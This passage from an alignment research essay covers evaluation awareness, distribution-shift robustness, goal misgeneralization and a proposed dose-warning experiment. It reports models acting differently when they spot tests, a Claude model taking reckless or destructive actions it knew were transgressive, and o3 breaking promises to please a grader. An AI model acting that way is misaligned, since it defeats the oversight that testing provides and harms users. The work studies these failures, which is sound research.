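A cipher or an unusual dialect may suggest to a model that a researcher wrote the prompt. Models' ability to tell tests from real use, called evaluation awareness, already limits what developers can learn from staged scenarios. Anthropic explained that it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime because the model often remarked that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic therefore did not trust the model's behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models.

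Researchers cannot rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model's activations, they found a direction that separated standard test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to questions from an honesty test showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies did. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the signal was present before any post-training, and supervised fine-tuning strengthened it.

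Larger models are not necessarily more aware that they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that awareness increased regularly with size across 15 models, but it excluded the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen and found no regular increase across 11 models. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the signal of evaluation awareness was sometimes weaker in larger models.

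A prompt's format alone can make a model treat it as a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to judge whether conversations came from tests. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

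When format and purpose varied independently across prompts, in what amounts to a cue-conflict test, Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models had mostly been recognizing benchmark format. A researcher who changes a prompt's format to test a model's values may therefore also change whether the model treats the prompt as a test.

### Evaluation awareness in other languages

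In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour differently across languages. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Each request followed one of five notes in the same language. The table compares three of the notes with a plain introduction that mentioned neither monitoring nor testing, with results averaged over all models and languages.

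| Note before the request | Change in refusal of harmful requests | Change in refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs replies to improve the product | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| The company logs replies and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| This is a formal safety test | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

The formal test note raised refusal of harmful requests by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English, which brought refusal in the Indian languages to about the English level. This is a serious problem for invariance tests, because a model that detects the test could appear to treat all languages alike when it does not in ordinary use.

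The notes explicitly mentioned the test, so the experiment does not show that Tamil or Kannada makes a model suspicious. It may not show that awareness of a test caused the change either, since any serious warning might make a model more cautious. Nayan and colleagues found that models fulfilled 18.0% of harmful requests with no framing, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Garg and colleagues also cite research in which awareness had little effect on behaviour.

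The effect of language is hard to isolate. For example, *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B mathematics problems with either formal Urdu instructions to show each step or casual English instructions to give only the answer. Any difference in behaviour between the two could come from the language, the formality or the request for steps.

None of these studies measured whether an unfamiliar language or cipher, with no other cue, leads a model to treat a prompt as a possible test. This seems less likely with Hindi, which hundreds of millions of people speak, than with a cipher or an artificial dialect. If so, the shifts that researchers can control most precisely are also the ones a model is most likely to identify as artificial.

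### Does passing one test predict passing another?

Clymer and colleagues used 69 distribution shifts to test whether robustness is a single quality. If it were, success under one shift would predict success under others, and the differences between shifts would matter less. The study used reward models, which judge which of two answers better follows an instruction. Developers use these models to train other models. Some shifts were just large changes, such as from programming to history or from English to Spanish, while others tested for a particular mistake.

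To allow for differences in ability, they divided a model's accuracy after training on the original task, *S*, by the best accuracy it reached when it could also train on the new task, *T*:

elicitation = *S*/*T*.

This serves the same purpose as a correction for comprehension, because *T* would also be low if the model had read little Spanish.

LLaMA-30B did well on many of the large shifts. After training on programming problems, it judged answers to history questions with 84% accuracy, an elicitation of 87%. But probing shifts exposed failures that did not show up in these results. When an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient answer. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to favour answers typical of people on the internet, which usually also follow the instruction. Larger models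 did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones.

Language shifts had mixed results even within this set. For their benchmark, Clymer and colleagues selected 15 shifts that ordinary fine-tuning handled badly. These included one that required the model to judge answers in Spanish, but not the one with instructions in Spanish.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked the question more directly in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. Better models tend to score higher on every dataset, so the researchers first used each saved version's score on the original dataset to predict its score on each of the others. They then checked whether versions that beat this prediction on one of the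 other datasets also beat it on another.

Two tests could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, with no consistent pattern. An OPT model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one shifted test and 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another. These are older models and a narrow language task, so the result may not apply to values. But it is a reason not to infer general robustness from one test, even when every test uses the same kind of question.

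Which tests researchers choose matters as much as how many they run. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) ranked question-answering models by their scores on shifted tests and by how much they relied on shortcuts, then compared the rankings. Many shifted tests gave rankings similar to the shortcut ranking, but some gave rankings unrelated to it and were less informative than an ordinary test. A language-shift test is therefore most useful when researchers already suspect that a model relies on language.

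### Has the evidence improved since 2023?

A sceptic could object that there may be little goal misgeneralization to predict. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for it "currently weak", although distribution shift was common. All of Hadshar's examples came from demonstrations rather than systems in use, and none had caused real harm. They also showed only behaviour, so they could not establish that a system had learned a goal.

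Hadshar added that in practice a wrong goal often looks like incompetence. A system that learns to call a tumour malignant when the photograph includes a ruler will be bad at diagnosis, so developers are unlikely to release it. The evidence might also have been weak because the AI systems of 2023 were not goal-directed enough, or because researchers lacked the tools to look inside them.

Later work has answered part of this. Tülu 3, a publicly released model, learned from ordinary training data to reject true claims about inventions. Models now also act more independently, and researchers can examine their activations. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5's activations indicated that, when it occasionally took reckless or destructive actions, it was aware that they were transgressive. Lack of understanding is therefore a poor explanation for those actions.

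Anthropic concluded that in the rare incidents with Mythos 5.1, the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. This would fit a model that had learned a proxy such as "finish the task" instead of the intended goal, "finish the task within the limits the user set". But training may have rewarded finishing the task by any means, in which case the fault lay in the reward. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Hadshar's description of the examples as confined to demonstrations is out of date, but the objection that behaviour does not reveal a goal still applies to most of the evidence.

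### What a failure can show

The limits of the analogy weaken a pass as evidence more than they weaken a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a model's values would hold in a dangerous situation. If its values would hold, the model has a 95% chance of passing a language test. If they would not hold, it still has an 80% chance of passing, because most ways for values to fail have nothing to do with language. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that its values would hold from 50% to only 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%.

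This asymmetry depends on the test being a good one. If confusion about the language raised the two failure rates from 5% and 20% to 20% and 30%, a failure would lower the probability only to 40%. If language failures were unrelated to dangerous ones, the failure rates would be equal and neither result would change the probability.

A failure can also answer a narrower question without any analogy. If a model understands a burglary request in Zulu and helps with it, its safety training did not make it refuse such requests in every language. Developers who were relying on that training to generalize would learn that it had failed in a mild case before they trusted it in a severe one.

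Researchers can also use mild shifts to study a mechanism they already have reason to think is general, such as a preference for whichever cue is easiest to learn. This can take little compute if small models are a good guide to larger ones. Clymer and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B's accuracy across the 69 shifts correlated at 0.95 with LLaMA-30B's, and that the correlation for a model with 3 billion parameters was 0.74. But all these models were within about a factor of ten in size, so the result is weak evidence about much larger systems.

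Looking inside a model may make the extension safer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) used the internal processes behind a model's answers to predict whether it would still be correct when conditions changed, including the language of the names in a problem. Finding that the same process controls refusal in a foreign language and restraint in a long task would directly support the analogy's premise. So far, this method has predicted correctness on simple tasks, not values.

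### Training on the test

When a test reveals a failure, the obvious fix is to add similar examples to the training data. Some alignment researchers want to go further and include a wide range of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control, in many different settings. The experiments with language tags give some reason to think this could work, because varied training data preserved the intended behaviour.

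Once a situation appears in the training data, it no longer tests generalization to new situations. When Clymer and colleagues replaced only about six of 650 training examples with examples from the test conditions, the results changed completely for most of the shifts they tried. Adding such examples can help repair a known fault, but the improved score no longer indicates what the model would do in conditions that nobody anticipated. Their benchmark restricts extra training data partly because such data could weaken the analogy with tasks that people cannot judge.

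Training on staged dangers could also backfire. If the scenarios resemble one another, a model may learn to behave well in that kind of scenario, and a capable model may learn to recognize them as staged. Supporters of broader training reply that greater variety would make this less likely, and that leaving the most important decisions out of training is also risky.

One compromise is to keep some conditions out of training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents used one set of tests to develop remedies for problems such as power-seeking, and the study evaluated those remedies on a second set with new scenarios, subjects or formats. Both sets targeted the same mechanism, because a remedy for one mechanism may not work on another. The study also used an automated auditor that invented new scenarios during long conversations.

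Using language as a held-out condition would mean leaving some languages out of safety training, which would put their speakers at risk if the model were a public product. Researchers can avoid this by training a separate experimental model, but they must then assume that the public model generalizes in the same way.

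## How should such an experiment be designed?

The experiment proposed here would train a model to warn users about dangerous doses of medicine, then test whether its warnings depend on the danger or on the language of the prompt. Nobody has run it, and the results used to illustrate it are invented.

### The dose-warning experiment

In each prompt, the user quotes a medicine's maximum daily dose, says how much they take and asks a practical question. For example, the leaflet for an invented medicine sets a limit of 40 mg a day. The user takes 30 mg every morning and evening and wants to know how many 10 mg tablets to buy for a week. The answer is 42, but a good reply also warns that 60 mg a day is over the limit. If the limit were 80 mg, a good reply would just give the number of tablets.

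Because the medicines are invented and the prompt states the limit, the model needs no medical knowledge in either language. The same amount should be dangerous for some medicines and safe for others, so the model can't learn to warn based on the size of the number alone.

The researchers write the prompts in two languages that the model knows about equally well, such as German (language A) and Spanish (language B). The intended value is to warn whenever the dose is dangerous, and the proxy is to warn whenever the prompt is in language A. Let *q* be the share of training examples in which the two rules agree, meaning that the dose is dangerous and the prompt is in A, or the dose is safe and the prompt is in B. With 4,000 examples, the training sets would be as follows.

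| *q* | Dangerous, A | Safe, B | Dangerous, B | Safe, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The examples in the last two columns are the distinguishing cases, and their share, 1 − *q*, corresponds to α in the theory of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. In two of their three maze environments, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until α reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. The *q* values of 0.95 and 0.8 give shares of 5% and 20%, on either side of the 10% threshold. A version with *q* = 0.99 would also be worth adding, because language models may need only 1%, like the agents in the third environment.

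Most finished chatbots already warn about overdoses, so the researchers should start with a model that rarely does so unprompted. They should also keep a copy that they don't train further. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recommend comparing a changed model with an identical copy that did not go through the same history, over repeated runs. Any difference comes from the training, but the comparison does not show which part of the training caused it. The version with *q* = 0.5 helps identify that part, because it has the same number of warnings but no link between danger and language.

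### What each explanation predicts

The test uses new medicines and equal numbers of prompts in all four combinations of danger and language.

| Explanation | Dangerous, A | Dangerous, B | Safe, A | Safe, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value | Warns | Warns | No warning | No warning |
| Language proxy | Warns | No warning | Warns | No warning |
| Always warn | Warns | Warns | Warns | Warns |
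| Warn only if the dose is dangerous and the prompt is in A | Warns | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| Intended value, but the model does not understand B | Warns | Same rate as for safe doses in B | No warning | Same rate as for dangerous doses in B |

When *q* is 1.0, every explanation except "always warn" can fit the training data. Two of them can also produce the same test results. A model that can't read B and doesn't warn when confused will warn only about dangerous doses in A, as would a model that follows the combined rule.

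A comprehension question can separate these two. The researchers ask the model whether the user's daily amount exceeds the limit, using a new conversation so that the question does not prompt a warning in the main test. They should also ask the model to write a warning in B, because a model that has practised warnings only in A may recognize the danger but express it badly. They can then compare the languages on prompts that the model understood in both, or apply the comprehension correction described earlier.

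Real models will probably not match any row exactly. Imagine that a model warns about 96% of dangerous doses in A, 60% of dangerous doses in B, 30% of safe doses in A and 4% of safe doses in B. Three numbers summarize this pattern:

- **Effect of danger:** the average rate for dangerous doses minus the average for safe ones, 78 − 17 = 61 points.
- **Effect of language:** the average rate in A minus the average in B, 63 − 32 = 31 points.
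- **Interaction:** the effect of danger in A minus its effect in B, 66 − 56 = 10 points.

The interaction matters because different rules can produce the same two main effects. Both main effects are 50 for a model that follows the combined rule, and also for a model that follows the intended rule half the time and the language proxy the other half. The interaction is 100 for the first model and zero for the second.

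Researchers should report all four rates as well as the summary, so that others can work out how often the model would err with a different mix of cases. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, used this principle to build tests in which the share of misleading questions ranged from zero to half. Each model's expected error changes linearly with that share.

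### Controls

Language A may have an advantage unrelated to the experiment, as English seemed to have over Spanish in the language-tag study. Half of the training runs should therefore swap the languages' roles, so that dangerous doses coincide with language B.

Another version should use a meaningless tag in place of language. All prompts are in the same language, but each includes a line such as "Ref: K7" or "Ref: M2", and one of the tags coincides with danger. A tag doesn't make a prompt harder to understand or suggest where the user lives. If the model relies on the tag as much as it relied on language, the earlier result doesn't need an explanation specific to language.

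*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used this kind of control in studying how opening words such as "Alright" help a model solve problems. When the researchers replaced "Alright" with "Duck" throughout the training data, "Duck" became nearly as effective a cue. The effect therefore depended on how the word was used in the training data rather than on its normal meaning.

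The researchers should also train with several languages, for example by spreading the dangerous doses across four languages and the safe ones across four others. A model that uses language as a cue then has to learn which languages belong to each group. Prompts in a ninth language show what the model does when it has no such association.

Researchers can use the same doses with other changes of form, such as Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters, two dialects of English, or plain and encoded text. Artificial dialects would let them increase the change in steps. In every version, they should paraphrase the prompts to keep any fixed phrase from becoming a cue and to measure how much warnings vary with wording alone.

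Researchers should hold back one kind of shift, perhaps encoding, until they have settled the training settings, prompts and scoring rules, and then test it once. If they saw the results earlier, they could adjust the experiment, even unintentionally, until it gave the result they expected.

The analysis also needs controls. The researchers can train one model to warn about every dose in A and another to follow the combined rule, then check that the test identifies both correctly. They should also compare two sets of replies from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this second check, which it calls a null test.

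### Checking translations and dialects

Fluent speakers should check that every translation preserves the amount, the limit and the timing. Even the punctuation of numbers can cause errors. In German, "1.500 mg" means 1,500 milligrams, but an English reader would read it as 1.5. Using whole numbers below 1,000 avoids this problem.

When a single system translates every prompt, its patterns of wording can appear in all of them. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) used only one system and acknowledges that it therefore cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of how that system translates into it. Using two systems, or having people translate some of the prompts, would show whether the choice of translator affects the results.

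Dialects are harder to produce, as Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) found when they created parallel conversations in nine national varieties of English for *DialectLLM*. Most earlier methods relied on a linguistic database that covers grammar but not spelling or vocabulary. One such method gave an Irish user the line "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators considered archaic.

The model that rewrote the text also learned to drop expressions of time, because an earlier set of instructions illustrated a rule about verb tenses by changing "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum". This error would be especially harmful in a study of doses, where losing the word "yesterday" could make two doses taken on different days look like an overdose.

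Oh and colleagues had native linguists check each rule and rate how common the feature was. They then applied very common features every time, moderately common ones 60% of the time and rare ones 30% of the time, which helps avoid caricature. Native speakers preferred their results to the earlier method's in about 99% of comparisons. The linguists also judged that up to 90% of a dialect's grammatical features are ones models should not reproduce in their own replies. The dose experiment should therefore not penalize a model for answering a dialect speaker in standard English.

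### Checking the judge

The researchers need to score each reply separately on whether it contains a warning, whether it answers the question, and what language it is in, because a model can refuse without giving a warning, and a warning in the wrong language may be useless. The test should also include harmless questions about quantities, such as how much sugar to buy for a week of baking, to check whether the model gives warnings where none are needed.

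Researchers will probably want a language model to score thousands of replies. Such judges are often least reliable in the languages where human checks are hardest to get. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared a safety judge's labels with human labels on 50 prompts per language and found 100% agreement in Korean but only 70% in Swahili. However, the people labelled Korean translations of the replies, so some of the disagreement in Swahili may come from translation.

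Translating replies into English before judging them does not solve the problem. Nawal and colleagues found that GPT-4o labelled 49.3% of replies in Lao as harmful, but 58.7% of the same replies after translation. For Haitian Creole, the share rose only from 48.7% to 51.3%. In Igbo and Swahili, the labels also depended on which translation system the researchers used.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects scores, and the effect varies by judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four judges in 27 languages on a five-point scale. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, on identical texts. Part of Gemma's increase may be due to a flaw in the comparison, because Gemma gave unusually low scores under the standard English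 instructions. Even so, a prompt that improves one judge may not improve another.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight reported no comparison with human or other reference labels, and some of the others made that comparison only in English. The review recommends validating a judge in each target language and having people check at least a sample of its decisions.

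It also helps to ask the judge a narrow question. In one category of harm, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed most about whether a reply was a refusal and least about whether it was safe. "Does this reply tell the user that the dose is too high?" is therefore a better question than "Is this reply safe?"

Researchers can correct for a judge's remaining errors if they know how often it makes them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a long-established formula. Let *w* be the share of replies that the judge labels as warnings, *S* the share of real warnings that it detects, and *F* the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as warnings. The true share of warnings is then

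(*w* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

If a model warns about 80% of dangerous doses in both languages, a judge that is less accurate in one language can still make the warning rates look different. With *S* = 95% and *F* = 2% in language A, the judge reports warnings in 76% of replies. With *S* = 80% and *F* = 10% in language B, it reports them in 66%. The formula gives the true rate of 80% in both cases.

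The researchers have to estimate *S* and *F* from human labels, which adds uncertainty. If fluent speakers label 100 real warnings and 100 other replies in B, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about ±9 points, however many replies the judge scores. With 400 of each, the margin is about ±5 points. For a small experiment, having people label every reply may be simpler.

### How many prompts?

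A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and to require 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of prompts this requires. For two independent groups of prompts with warning rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

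Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% requires *n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290 independent prompts in each of the four cells, or about 1,160 in all.

Asking the same questions in both languages makes the comparison more efficient, because some questions are more likely than others to draw a warning in either language. If the correlation between the results in A and B is 0.5, about 150 matched pairs are enough. The researchers must analyse the difference within each pair instead of comparing the two averages as if they were unrelated.

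Translations and paraphrases of one question do not count as independent prompts. Miller gives the example of a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points instead of the correct 1.62. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit when estimating uncertainty.

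Sampling several replies to each prompt also reduces noise, though with diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, four replies per prompt halve the variance, but no number of replies could reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, just to get steadier results. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study and can even increase the overall variance.

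A statistically insignificant result does not show that language has no effect. With 290 prompts per cell and warning rates near 80%, the margin of error on a difference between languages is about 6.5 percentage points. Even if the two measured rates were identical, the data could not rule out a difference of five points. Researchers who want to claim that a value transferred fully should decide beforehand the largest difference they would count as negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

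### How many training runs?

Using more prompts measures one trained model more precisely, but it can't show what the training data usually produces, because every reply depends on the same training run, including its random starting values and the order of its examples. If that run happened to favour the language proxy, the results from all 1,160 prompts would reflect that chance outcome.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied more across three runs that differed only in their random seed than it did with any change to the data or method the study tested. The paper estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

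For the dose experiment, let τ be the standard deviation of the warning rate between runs and *R* the number of runs. If each run has *n* independent prompts, the standard error of the average rate *p* is approximately

√[(τ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / *R*].

If τ is 5 points, *p* is 80% and *n* is 290, one run has a standard error of 5.5 points. Using 10,000 prompts would reduce it only to about 5. The researchers would need about six runs at each value of *q* to detect a ten-point difference between two values with 80% power. Four values of *q*, two assignments of the languages and six runs of each combination make 48 runs, which is practical with a small model.

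The researchers should report the result of every run as well as the average. If three runs learned the intended value and three learned the language proxy, the models would on average warn about half of the dangerous doses in B, even though none of the six would warn at that rate.

### Registering predictions

Before training begins, the researchers should publish the prediction table, the main comparisons, how small a difference must be to count as negligible, and the rules for excluding replies. They should also say which explanation they expect to fit at each value of *q*. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* registered 20 of its test sets in advance.

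Almost any pattern of generalization can seem reasonable once the results are known. If the model ignored danger in Spanish, someone could say that it knew German better, and if it ignored danger in German, that the German examples were more distinctive. Unexpected findings are still worth reporting, but they need a new experiment to test them.

### What internal measurements could add

The comprehension question shows whether a model can recognize a dangerous dose when asked, but not whether it does so while answering a question about tablets. To test for that, researchers could train a probe on the model's activations to tell dangerous doses from safe ones. The training examples should include dangerous and safe doses in both languages, because a probe trained only on dangerous doses in language A and safe ones in language B might detect the language instead of the danger.

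In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how such measurements can complement behavioural tests. They had GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal in small mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests it was not relying on a particular layout. But when a maze contained a useless key, the model picked it up on 17% of attempts, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key.

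Probes could recover a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks poor may therefore be sensible given a mistaken map. Similarly, if a model fails to warn in Spanish and the probe finds no sign of danger in its activations, the model may not have detected the overdose. If the probe does find a sign of danger, the failure probably lies between detecting the danger and giving a warning.

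A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers should also change the model's activations directly. Without changing the prompt, they could strengthen the activation pattern for danger and, separately, the pattern that distinguishes German from Spanish, then compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size. If strengthening the German pattern produced warnings about safe doses and strengthening the danger pattern had little effect, that would be strong evidence that the model relied on language.

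### When to call it a goal

Even a perfect match with the language proxy shows only that the model's warnings depend on language. This conditional behaviour can satisfy Shah and colleagues' minimal definition of goal misgeneralization, but a fixed habit could produce the same replies. Calling it a goal in a stronger sense requires evidence that the model chooses its actions for what they achieve.

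Psychologists use a method called devaluation to distinguish goal-directed action from habit in animals. As *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then feeds it until it no longer wants any. A rat that presses the lever to get food should stop, while a rat that acts from habit should continue. Both results occur, and extensive training makes habit more likely.

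In the dose experiment, the prompt could mention that the tablets are sugar pills for a training exercise. A model that warns to prevent harm would then have little reason to warn, but one that reacts to any amount above a limit would still do so. The researchers could also change how the model can warn the user. For example, an app might show the user only the number of tablets but give the model a separate button for sending an alert. A model whose goal is to alert the user to danger should use the button, even though its training included only written warnings. If a model used the button for every German user, including those taking safe doses, this would suggest that it had something like the language proxy as its goal.

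Another test changes what the model believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do what users and developers want or what they think the grader, an automatic scoring system, will reward. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke a promise in order to finish its task 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after the second. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time.

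The researchers' first attempts changed the model's beliefs about only one party, and failed because models assumed the other parties wanted the same thing. Giving the parties opposite preferences solved this. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party every time in a set of short programming tasks. They limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

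The same approach could work for medicines. One copy of the dose-warning model would read documents in which medicine X is harmful above 40 mg a day and medicine Y is harmless in any amount. The other would read documents with the two medicines swapped. The documents would describe the medicines' effects without mentioning warnings, so the models would have no behaviour to imitate, and the test prompts would leave out the leaflet. If each copy warned in both languages about the medicine it believed to be harmful, its warnings would depend on expected harm and not just on a comparison of two numbers in the prompt.

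In all these tests, a language model may produce the expected response by extending the many descriptions of human behavior in its training data, a weakness that Schulz and Scheuber emphasize in psychiatric research on AI. For example, a model might stop warning about sugar pills because a sensible pharmacist in a story would. The most convincing evidence would therefore combine unfamiliar situations, several ways of achieving the same outcome, and interventions on the model's activations.

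| Result | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| Warnings follow language in one trained model that understands both languages | This model's warnings depend on language |
| The same happens across training runs, after swapping the languages and with new wordings | This kind of training tends to produce language-dependent warnings, which is goal misgeneralization in the minimal sense |
| The model also finds new ways to warn speakers of the favoured language, and stops when its warnings would no longer reach them | The model probably pursues warning those speakers as a goal |
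| Changing the model's beliefs about harm changes its warnings in both languages, it finds new ways to warn, and it stops when there is no harm to prevent | The model probably pursues the intended goal, at least in situations like those tested |
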